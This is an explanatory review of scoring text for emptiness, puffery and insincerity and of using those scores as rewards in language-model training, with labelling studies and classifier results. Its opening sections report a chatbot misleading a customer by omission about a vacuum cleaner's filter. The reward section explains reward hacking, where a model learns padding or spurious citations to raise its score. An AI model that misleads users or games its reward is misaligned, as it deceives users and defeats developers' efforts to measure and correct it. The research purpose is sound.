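# Scoring text for substance and sincerity, and using the scores to train language models

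## Empty and insincere text, and how a score becomes a training reward

Software can score text for substance and sincerity by estimating whether a passage gives its reader information and whether its producer stands behind what it asserts. Interest in such scoring has grown with large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to continue a passage word by word, because their output stays fluent even when it contains nothing useful. Editors can use the scores to filter documents, and researchers can use them to compare models. Developers can also use them as a reward, adjusting a model until its answers score higher. Most rewards that researchers have studied measure general human preference or factual accuracy, and few experiments have trained a model on a score for emptiness.

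Empty and insincere text is popularly called slop, a word for the low-quality, generic text that language models often produce. The word is too broad to score, so a scorer needs a narrower target. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual error, seven repetition and five low information density.

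### Three faults that come apart

Vacuous text is fluent but gives the reader little or no information relevant to the question. It can still be sincere. A manager who writes that a strong team is one whose members work well together may believe it, but the reader learns almost nothing about what makes a team strong.

Puffery is promotional praise or grand wording that makes no checkable claim. In "Our magnificent kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes", only "magnificent" is puffery, and a buyer can test the rest with a stopwatch. A scorer that counted grand adjectives would penalize this sentence and pass the manager's sentence, which has none.

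Insincere text asserts something its producer does not believe, or asserts it without regard to whether it is true. Such text can still be detailed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange in which a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that traps allergens. The chatbot has a product table that the customer cannot see. The table lists two machines with the filter, the cheaper of which costs $302, and a $268 machine whose filter type is unspecified. The chatbot recommends the $268 machine as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and adds that it is corded and bagless. These details are specific and true, but the customer may well buy a machine without the filter they asked for.

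### Whether the fault lies in the speaker or in the text

In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) defined bullshit, a term later researchers kept, by the speaker's attitude to the truth. A liar has to think he knows the truth, since he is steering his audience away from it. The bullshitter does not care what is true, and Frankfurt took this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think him a patriot, not to give them false beliefs about American history, and he hides from them that he does not care whether what he says is true. Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the genuine article but is still a fake because of how it was made.

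In *Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen began by collecting counterexamples to Frankfurt's account, then decided that he and Frankfurt were describing different things. Cohen had academic prose in mind, and he located the fault in the text. His central case is "unclarifiable unclarity", which is obscure writing that nobody can make clear without turning it into a different statement. An honest student who believes such a passage and repeats it shows no disregard for truth, but what she says is still bullshit in Cohen's sense. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth may also happen to say something clear and correct, which wouldn't count as bullshit in that sense.

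Cohen also gives a test that he credits to Arthur Brown. If adding a "not" to a statement, or removing one, leaves it exactly as plausible as before, the statement was unclear. Cohen treats this as a sufficient sign of unclarity, not a necessary one, and he allows that a text can have other faults, such as grossly bad argument or speculation that nobody could ever check. The test would miss the manager's sentence about teams, because its negation is absurd. Platitudes are clear, so vacuous text includes more than the unclarifiable text Cohen describes.

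Cohen had declined to define "clear". In his reply, according to the magazine Prospect's summary of the exchange, Frankfurt asked how unclear a text must be to count as nonsense, and how a reader can tell a text that is obscure by nature from one that is merely original and complex. Anyone who builds an automatic scorer faces the same questions, because a program that treats difficulty as emptiness will mark down hard, original work along with the nonsense.

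The two accounts require different evidence. On Frankfurt's account, if a fake can match a genuine text word for word, even a skilled reader cannot tell them apart from the text alone. A scorer would need to know what the speaker believed and whether it influenced what she said. On Cohen's account, a competent reader needs only the text. Cohen thought this was a practical advantage, since critics can see the text but not how it was produced.

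With a language model the process is a little less hidden, because a researcher can query the model separately about the same fact. Liang and colleagues do this for their Bullshit Index, which relates the probability a model assigns to a statement to the claim it then outputs. Whether such a probability counts as a belief is contested. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, whom Liang and colleagues cite, insist that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues answer that it is enough to look at how a system internally represents reality and which outcomes it prioritizes, which they call its effective belief and effective intent.

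### Four forms of misleading output

Liang and colleagues sort the text itself into four categories, adapted from earlier work on human bullshit. The examples below come from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and the last column follows from the definitions.

| Form | Definition | Example | What a scorer has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive wording with no substance | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." | The text |
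| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." | The text, and how much the speaker knows |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of the high risks | The text and the missing facts |
| Unverified claim | Confident assertion without evidence | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time." | The text and the evidence for the claim |

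A single reply can show several of these at once. The vacuum-cleaner answer palters about the filter, weasels with "may", and calls the machine a popular choice among customers, which nothing in the product table supports. Empty rhetoric includes both vacuous text and puffery. Weasel words overlap with hedging, which means qualifying a statement. Hedging is honest when it expresses real uncertainty and evasive when it only avoids commitment. Liang and colleagues' criteria list "might", "could" and "some" as signs of weaseling, but a careful forecaster also uses all three.

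Their definition of paltering also mentions an intention to mislead, so, like Frankfurt's account, it concerns the speaker's state of mind. The labels, however, come from an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to grade or compare texts. The judge grades the assistant's responses, so the labels mostly measure the output rather than the intention behind it.

### From a score to a reward

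The usual way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, people compare answers. Next, a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, the answer that an annotator chose and the answer that she rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. Developers fit those numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula:

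P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a precise answer A has a score of 2.0 and a vague answer B has a score of 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the formula gives an 82 per cent chance that an annotator prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice she made. That is 0.20 if she chose A and 1.70 if she chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

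The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both leaves it at 82 per cent, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reasons, so picking A for its length trains the reward model in the same way as picking it for its content.

Most of the methods below would work with any number in place of r. The number could come from a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to categorize or score text, or from an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria.

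The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers then train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, often choosing from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

Other methods change the policy by pursuing an explicit objective: the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from a frozen reference copy of the model. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

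π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the ideal trained policy. With β at 0.5, if one answer scores a point above another, its relative probability rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. The factor is the same whether the extra point came from a fact or from padding. This allows reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure.

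Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. It treats β times the logarithm of π/π_ref as the reward, puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the preference pairs directly. It is simple to run and takes little compute. But the training only has to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and often both become less probable, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to kinds of answer that aren't in the data. Training on pairs of plain and inflated answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write plain ones.

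Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates new answers, the scorer rates them, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a better result than expected and lowers the rest. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected result at each token, and the advantage is the difference between the actual result and that estimate. PPO also limits each update. With the limit at 0.2, for instance, it stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20 per cent.

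Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 become advantages of about 1.4, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.2. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an empty opening sentence in the best answer is reinforced as strongly as the facts that follow it. The division can also amplify noise. Four answers with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1, 1, −1 and 1, even if a hundredth of a point is well within the judge's error. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but it learns less from hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed.

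### How to tell whether a scorer works

If 100 of 1,000 answers are vacuous and a classifier flags 120 answers, 60 of them correctly, its precision (the share of flagged answers that are vacuous) is 0.50 and its recall (the share of vacuous answers that it flags) is 0.60. It classifies 900 answers correctly, but so would a classifier that flagged nothing. When a judge's approval serves as a reward, the 40 vacuous answers that it accepts matter most. They give it a false-positive rate (the share of bad answers that it accepts as good) of 40 per cent.

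Unlike precision and recall, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold for a flag. It is the probability that a randomly drawn vacuous answer gets a higher emptiness score than a randomly drawn substantive one, so guesswork gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful reward. Best-of-n and GRPO use scores to rank answers to the same prompt, but if researchers compute AUROC on answers pooled from many prompts, a scorer can get a high value by separating dull topics from lively ones.

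Chance-corrected agreement deals with the classifier that flags nothing. Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen) is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed between two raters and p_e is the agreement they would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. For the classifier above p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.804, so κ is 0.49. For the one that flags nothing, κ is zero. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. Gwet's AC1 estimates luck differently and falls less when one label dominates, which is why Shaib and colleagues report it beside kappa.

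How accurate a judge appears can depend on the statistic used. On weasel words, Liang and colleagues' judge matched the majority of human raters in 83.3 per cent of 30 scenarios, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 79 per cent agreement. Liang and colleagues attribute the low κ to how common the label was rather than to real disagreement. They may be right, but when nearly every answer gets the label, 30 scenarios include too few answers without weasel words to show whether the judge can recognise such answers.

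## How far people agree on which text is empty

Researchers need human labels to train and check a scorer, but people disagree a good deal about which text is empty. The most detailed evidence comes from Shaib and colleagues, who turned their 19 experts' definitions of slop into a labelling guide and hired three professional editors to apply it.

### Seven faults and three editors

The definitions contained eleven kinds of fault, which the researchers merged into seven codes. The agreement figures below are for news articles.

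| Code | What an editor marks | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words that carry little information | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | Material that does not serve the question or the purpose | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Factuality | Wrong, invented or misleading claims | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.11 | 0.51 |
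| Coherence | Sentences that don't connect or are hard to follow | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Tone | Unnatural phrasing, wordiness, needless jargon or an unsuitable voice | −0.11 | 0.20 |

Density and relevance are the guide's closest categories to vacuous text. Its example of irrelevance is a reply to "How can I improve my marathon time?" that lists the health benefits of running. The guide uses "bias" more broadly than people usually do, and includes a film review that gives the budget and the star rating but no opinion.

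The editors had 15 to 30 years of experience. They read texts by language models, which had written news articles from real headlines and answered search queries from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop as a whole, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each a code.

The editors' verdicts hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa for pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. On news articles alone, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.29. The label was not rare, since the editors called about a third of the articles slop. AC1, another measure of agreement, was also low on the news articles (0.12 to 0.42).

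The editors agreed more on density than on tone, but the density figure is high largely because two of them hardly ever used the code. Those two had an AC1 of 0.94 across all the texts, mostly because they left the same texts unmarked. The third editor used the code far more often and had an AC1 of only 0.23 and 0.30 with the other two.

### The same passages, opposite verdicts

The editors' highlights matched much better than their verdicts, with overlaps of 0.64 to 0.80. Shaib and colleagues calculated overlap as the share of one editor's highlighted characters that a second editor had also highlighted. This measure is generous because it scores a text in which neither editor marked anything as 1.0 and does not correct for chance. An editor who highlighted 60 per cent of an article at random would cover about 60 per cent of anybody else's marks, and one editor marked far more passages per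 news article (12.6) than the others did (5.9 and 3.7).

Some of the overlap is probably real, because editors can mark the same passages and still reach different verdicts. Suppose two editors highlight the same two padded sentences in a long article. One would cut them and publish, while the other thinks the whole piece needs rewriting. Their overlap is 1.0, but their verdicts are opposite. The guide allowed for this, since an editor could mark passages and still answer "no" if the faults were minor. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes a similar split in another labelling task, where readers divided a text at the same places but disagreed about each segment's function.

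The editors also weighed the faults differently. Density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted one editor's verdicts. Only density significantly predicted another's, and no code significantly predicted the third's.

Disagreement of this kind could arise because some readers are stricter or because their tastes differ. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish between the two in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of them, both experienced researchers in natural language processing (NLP), labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in NLP papers as annoying or legitimate. Finding a phrase annoying is related to finding it empty, though not the same, and the labelling problem is much alike. Leaving out unreadable items, one researcher found 91 uses annoying and the other 66. If the second had only been more tolerant, all 66 would have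 been among the 91, but only 19 were. Some items were repeated without warning, and on these each researcher agreed with their own earlier labels far more than with the other's. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the readers, and less of it from carelessness.

### Which faults predicted the verdict

Texts that the editors judged to be slop tended to have more highlights. The correlation was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for question answering. The procedure accounts for part of this, because the editors gave their verdict first and the guide's instructions were to add highlights if they had judged the text to be slop.

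Shaib and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each code changes the odds of a slop verdict. Over all the texts, each of the seven codes raised the odds. Relevance had the largest coefficient, at 0.06, but density and tone were at 0.05, so the ranking means little.

In news, the significant predictors were relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias, while in question answering the strongest were factuality and structure. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the answers were short, which may have left little room for padding or drift. A scorer trained on the question-answering verdicts would learn mainly to spot errors and repetition, and could easily pass an accurate answer that gave the reader nothing new.

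### Crowd raters and an LLM judge

Liang and colleagues tested their four categories of misleading output on a much larger group. Each of 1,200 participants judged one chatbot reply for one category, so ten people judged each of 30 replies in each category. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. Agreement on paltering may have been low partly because participants saw only the conversation and not the facts that the chatbot had left out.

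Liang and colleagues then compared an LLM judge with the majority vote of the ten raters. The judge matched the majority in 90 per cent of cases for unverified claims, the category closest to fact-checking, and in 83 per cent for weasel words. The match was lowest, at 70 per cent, for both paltering and empty rhetoric, the latter being the category closest to vacuous text. A majority of ten is more stable than a single rater, but a six-to-four vote is a weak standard for testing a judge, and the researchers counted ties as a yes.

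The judge matched the raters every time in all four categories when at least 80 per cent of them agreed. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable when people clearly concur. This result shows very little about hard cases, because the 80 per cent rule excludes them. For empty rhetoric, a 70 per cent match on 30 replies means nine mismatches, all on replies where fewer than 80 per cent of raters agreed. Suppose that 12 of the 30 replies met the 80 per cent threshold. The judge would then have matched the majority on only nine of the other 18. Twelve matches out of twelve would also be weak evidence that the judge is reliable on easy replies, since a judge that erred on one in five of them would still have a 7 per cent chance of getting all twelve right.

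In a second study, 300 people read the judge's verdicts and its reasoning before saying whether they agreed. Individually they agreed 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the category, and the majority agreed with the judge in every case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations probably anchored people. Nobody read an argument for the opposite verdict, so the study can't show whether people agreed because the judge was correct or because its reasoning was persuasive.

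### How a rare label lowers kappa

A low kappa can also come from simple arithmetic. Suppose two editors each label 90 per cent of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81 per cent of texts and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. If half the texts are empty, each editor flags half, and luck alone would produce 50 per cent agreement:

κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

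Now suppose that only five texts in 100 are empty. On average each editor flags 4.5 of those and 9.5 of the other 95, which makes 14. Luck would now produce agreement of 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76:

κ = (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25

The editors are exactly as careful as before.

The lower figure, kappa, reflects real disagreement about which texts are empty, even though AC1 for the same labels would be 0.76. Of the 14 texts that one editor flags, the other flags only five, so about two flags in three are wrong by the second editor's judgement. AC1 is high because the editors agree about the many acceptable texts. For anyone building a scorer for emptiness, kappa is the better warning because the flags need to be right.

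Kappa and AC1 also differ widely on real labels. Zamaraeva and colleagues report a kappa of 0.18 and an AC1 of 0.86 for agreement on annoying phrases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether points in human peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7 per cent of the points, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

### What noisy labels do to a scorer

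A classifier trained on one editor's flags for the same 100 texts would get 14 texts labeled empty, more than nine of which aren't. Random mistakes partly cancel out as the training set grows, but habitual ones don't, so if the editor flags all jargon, the classifier will learn to do the same.

Errors in the labels also distort tests of a classifier. A perfect classifier would flag only the five empty texts, but measured against the editor's labels it would have a precision of 90 per cent (4.5/5) and a recall of 32 per cent (4.5/14). A worse classifier that copied the editor's mistakes would score better. When Shaib and colleagues had language models label their texts, the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero. The editors agreed so little with each other that it is hard to know how much of this was due to errors by the models.

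Averaging several people's ratings of the same text reduces noise. In *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far a chatbot defers to its user, one automatic judge had a correlation of 0.54 with single human ratings and 0.77 with the median rating of items that had at least four. The judge was the same, so the lower figure partly reflected noise in the ratings. Some of that noise may have come from haste, as the median rater spent 49 seconds on an item that takes about 82 seconds to read. Averaging helps less where readers disagree because their tastes differ, since the mean of two groups' ratings may not describe either group.

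Noisy labels are more useful for comparing groups of texts than for scoring single texts. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two readers seldom picked the same annoying phrases, yet both found almost none in papers from 2019 and roughly one in ten in papers from 2026. Labels like these could show that one model writes worse than another. They are harder to use for rewarding a model, because training needs a score for each answer.

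### Whole texts, passages and pairs

A verdict on a whole text is quick to collect and can be used directly as a reward, since it gives one value per answer. But each reader has to decide how much padding is too much, and they may agree less on longer texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), human coders disagreed more about longer texts, and none of the other five text features tested had a significant effect.

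Highlighted passages show where the fault is, and they let researchers set the threshold, for instance at a given share of highlighted words. They take longer to collect, and some editors will always mark more than others. They also suit some faults badly, since an answer that leaves out the one thing the reader asked for may have no passage to highlight.

Asking readers which of two texts is emptier removes the need for a threshold, but readers' tastes still differ. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to choose the better written of two literary excerpts, one human and one AI. Among readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing, kappa was 0.41 when the AI text came from ordinary prompting and 0.67 when it came from a model trained on the author's books. Among college-educated general readers, it was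 0.08 and 0.12. With ordinary prompting, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers preferred the AI ones, so a reward model could learn opposite preferences from the two groups. The MFA readers agreed far more than the three editors had, but they judged different texts and answered a different question, so the use of pairs may not explain the higher agreement.

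Pairwise comparisons were also unreliable when people were asked about slop directly. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) asked visitors to a website to pick the sloppier of two outputs, or mark both. About a quarter of the accepted votes marked both. The researchers turned the votes into ratings for 18 models, and 15 of the ratings fell within the range expected if all the models were equally sloppy. This was partly because they used a form of Elo, a rating system from chess, in which ratings keep fluctuating however many votes come in. They recommend fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once instead.

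When people must choose between two bad answers, their choice doesn't show that both are bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, partly avoid this problem by pairing a model's paragraph with an expert's edit of it. They assume the edit is better, and the two texts differ only where the expert changed something. Nine experienced writers later compared texts ranked by a scorer trained on such pairs. They agreed with its ranking 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

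## Classifiers trained to detect puffery, vagueness and hedging

People agree much better about whether a single word is promotional than about whether a whole text is empty. In *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), three researchers labelled adjectives in grant applications, and kappa for each pair was between 0.60 and 0.78 before any discussion, compared with close to zero for the editors' slop verdicts. Most of the classifiers below are trained to detect a narrow fault of this kind, usually one sentence at a time.

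### Building a puffery classifier

Wikipedia editors can tag a sentence as "puffery" or "peacock" if it promotes its subject without giving verifiable information, for example by calling someone a "renowned journalist". Bertsch and Bethard (2021), in *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia*, collected 284 tagged sentences as positive examples. Wikipedia has no tag for clean sentences, so they tried three ways of finding 284 negative examples.

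To compare the three, they trained a simple classifier on each set. It used a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order, and gave each word a weight. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Source of the clean sentences | F1 | Some of the words with the most weight | What the classifier learned |
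|---|---|---|---|
| The same article as the puffery | 0.542 | most, dr, famous | Little, since many "clean" sentences contained puffery that nobody had tagged |
| A random article | 0.780 | school, training, film | Which topics attract puffery |
| An article on a similar topic | 0.658 | great, successful, impressive | Promotional words |

Random articles gave the highest F1 because the classifier could do well just by recognising the subject. Editors tag articles about education, film and business more often than others. Bertsch and Bethard kept the third set.

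A bag of words loses the context, so they also tried RoBERTa, an encoder, which is a language model that turns a whole sentence into numbers reflecting how its words relate. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the labelled sentences, and F1 rose to 0.726. That is only modestly above the 0.667 that a classifier would get by flagging every sentence, since half the sentences were puffery.

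Wikipedia allows praise that has a proper source, so Bertsch and Bethard inserted the marker "CITE" wherever a sentence had a citation. This brought the largest gain, raising RoBERTa's F1 to 0.963. The test set had only 57 sentences, so one more missed case would lower F1 by nearly two points, but the gain was far larger than that. The classifier does not read the cited source, and Bertsch and Bethard warn that spurious citations could probably fool it. A language model rewarded with this score could learn to add citations to its puffery.

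A classifier of this type outputs a probability, and its builder chooses how high that probability must be for a sentence to be flagged. A balanced test set makes that choice look easier than it is. The precision and recall behind the 0.963 imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the clean sentences. If only 20 sentences in 1,000 were puffery, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 65 clean ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Bertsch and Bethard allowed for this when they built a bot that checks recently edited pages. The bot samples 15 sentences from a page and lists the page for human editors only if more than half of them look like puffery.

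### Hedges in biology and weasel words on Wikipedia

The last step in building a classifier is to test it on a new kind of text, because methods that work in one domain can do much worse in another. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) gave an early demonstration in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, which describes a competition they organised for 23 teams. The teams had to find sentences with hedges in biology papers and sentences with weasel words in Wikipedia paragraphs. Two linguists independently labelled each collection, and a chief annotator settled their differences.

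| | Biology | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 14,541 | 11,111 |
| Test sentences | 5,003 | 9,634 |
| Test sentences with a hedge or weasel word | 790 | 2,234 |
| F1 from flagging every sentence | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Best F1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Biologists hedge with a fairly small stock of words, such as "may", "suggest" and "probable", though some hedges, like "raises the question of", contain no single hedging word. Weasel words are more varied. Farkas and colleagues list examples from "some people claim" and "it is known" to "legendary", and note that any of them can be justified in context. The best F1 for identifying the exact phrase was 0.81 in biology and 0.37 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia systems mainly failed by missing weasel words. The winning system found only 52 per cent of the sentences that contained them, and every system had higher precision than recall.

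Adding data from the other domain helped some teams. One team reported that, after it fixed a bug, training on both collections raised its Wikipedia F1 from 0.47 to 0.59, just below the score of a system trained on Wikipedia alone.

The biology detector is the more accurate of the two, but the hedges it finds often aren't faults. A doctor who writes "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", one of Farkas and colleagues' examples, is being properly careful about a diagnosis. The biology labels mark uncertainty whether or not the writer had good reason for it, so a reward that penalised these hedges would teach a model to sound sure even when doubt is justified.

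### Wikipedia's tone checker

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has built a puffery detector for everyday use. Its first models classified whole articles and performed poorly. The foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) lists four fine-tuned encoders with accuracies between 0.53 and 0.62 on a test set that was half positive. Their best F1 was 0.643, below the 0.667 that comes from flagging every article. Three of the four processed at most 512 tokens, so they could miss puffery late in a long article. The fourth processed up to 4,096 and caught 77 per cent of the tagged articles, but its accuracy was only 0.57. The foundation also prompted two general language models, Aya 23 and Gemma, on 522 examples. The better result was a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24, worse than the small encoders' results.

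The Wikimedia Foundation then moved to classifying single paragraphs for Tone Check, a feature that prompts new editors to reconsider promotional wording before they publish. Its *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025) describes collecting evaluation data from edits that other editors had reverted with a comment citing the neutrality policy. The clean examples were short edits by experienced users to the same articles, which avoids the topic problem that Bertsch and Bethard encountered.

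Reverts are easy to collect but miss many edits that contain puffery. The Wikimedia Foundation found in October 2024 that 56 per cent of the new content edits by newer volunteers on English Wikipedia contained peacock words, and that editors had reverted only 22 per cent of those. Such edits were 46.7 per cent more likely to be reverted than the rest, so the rate for the rest was about 15 per cent. A revert without its comment is therefore weak evidence of a problem with tone, and the absence of a revert is even weaker evidence that the tone is fine.

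In a design document, the Wikimedia Foundation asked for the prompt to appear only when the model's confidence was at least 90 per cent. In a published test call, the model assigned the phrase "this is a great example of work" a probability of 0.882, just below the threshold. A high threshold suits a tool that interrupts people, because a needless warning might put off a new volunteer. When a classifier is used as a reward, catching puffery matters more than avoiding false alarms, because any puffery it misses receives the full reward.

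The Wikimedia Foundation began a trial of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. It reported that the prompt appeared in 421 editing sessions in the first two weeks, about 0.1 per cent of all edit attempts. Early results in *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* give some evidence that the flags track what editors dislike. Editors reverted 24.7 per cent of edits with several warnings and 13.8 per cent of edits with one. However, longer additions are more likely both to trigger warnings and to contain something an editor dislikes, so tone may not fully explain the difference. The Foundation has since made the feature standard on the partner Wikipedias.

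### Hype in grant applications

Batalo and colleagues drew 50 sentences for each of 11 adjectives that claim novelty, such as "innovative", "first" and "groundbreaking", from abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Under their guidelines, annotators decide whether an adjective is hype by checking whether it praises, whether it is hyperbolic and whether the sentence would mean the same without it. An adjective also counts as hype if a word like "truly" strengthens it or if it stands beside another hype word. In doubtful cases, annotators consider the tone of the whole sentence.

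The deletion test, which checks whether removing a word changes what a sentence means, comes close to the definition of puffery. Removing "innovative" from "We developed innovative technologies" loses nothing, but removing "novel" from "this treatment uses a novel approach" loses information, so "novel" is not hype there. A sentence is also not hype if it gives a reason for its claim, such as that no earlier study had examined the question.

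The three annotators disagreed on 119 of the 550 sentences. They settled 106 of these through discussion, and the researchers dropped the other 13, which removed the hardest cases from the data. Of the 537 sentences that remained, 392 were hype.

A fine-tuned BERT, a small encoder from 2018, labelled 86.1 per cent of the test sentences correctly. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on the task, scored 83.3 per cent, and a fourth researcher who had not seen the guidelines scored 82.4 per cent. Labelling every sentence as hype would have scored 73.1 per cent. The test set had about 108 sentences, so BERT labelled four more correctly than the researcher did.

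A classifier could reach much of this accuracy without understanding the sentence. "Groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" were labelled hype in all 200 sentences that contained them, largely because the guidelines treat them as hyperbole in any context. "First" was labelled hype in 34 per cent of cases and "innovative" in 82 per cent. A lookup table that gave each adjective its more common label would get 422 of the 537 sentences right, or 79 per cent. BERT's use of context added perhaps seven percentage points.

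The errors came where the adjective alone doesn't show whether a phrase is puffery. Models had trouble recognising harmless uses, and people had most trouble with "latest" and "emerging". Batalo and colleagues also point out that penicillin really was revolutionary, so judging some uses requires knowing the history of the field and when the author was writing. Pre-training on biomedical text didn't supply this knowledge in a usable form, as a biomedical version of BERT scored slightly lower than the ordinary one.

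### Specificity and information density

Puffery classifiers detect words that a text would be better without. A sentence-specificity classifier, trained on sentences labelled general or specific, detects details that vague text lacks, such as names, numbers and dates. These details raise a sentence's score even if they are useless or false. For example, Shaib and colleagues' labelling guide includes a sentence about a named Harvard researcher and her 2022 publication, which would score very high on specificity but counts as slop if the researcher doesn't exist.

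Density measures need no labels at all. One of the two that Shaib and colleagues used is token entropy. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability p(w) to every token w that could come next, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The entropy H is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, and 10 bits when there are 1,024 equally likely tokens. Shaib and colleagues ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, over each text and calculated the mean of H and how much it varied. They treat a high mean as a sign of low density. It is usually read as a sign of high density, because text that is hard to predict carries more information per word, while a stock phrase carries very little. Neither reading captures usefulness, since a string of random words or an invented name is also extremely hard to predict. The calculation also doesn't account for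 what the reader wanted to know, so an off-topic paragraph can have the same entropy as a good answer.

The other measure, propositional idea density, estimates how many ideas a text expresses per word. It counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusts for certain common sequences and divides by the number of words. In the manager's remark that "a strong team is one whose members work well together", five of the ten words count before adjustments, which gives 0.50. In "Our kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes", only three of the ten words count, so the informative sentence scores 0.30. Putting "magnificent" back in front of "kettle" raises the score to 0.36, so a model rewarded for idea density could learn to add puffery.

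### Predicting slop from many features

Combining many weak measures might work better than using one. Shaib and colleagues tried to predict their editors' judgments of slop from three sets of features. The lexical set included word lengths and the share of words used only once. The syntactic set covered parts of speech, the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree, the length of noun phrases and the use of the passive. The third set contained standard text metrics, such as density, repetition and readability.

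Across all the texts, the syntactic features did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 in a logistic regression and 0.68 with another linear method. Even at 0.68, the classifier would rank about one pair of texts in three in the wrong order. The margins of error were wide (±0.06 and ±0.09), and the standard metrics did better on news alone, so the syntactic features may not do best on new data. Shaib and colleagues suggest that readers respond to syntax without being able to describe it, which might explain why their experts' definitions hardly mentioned it.

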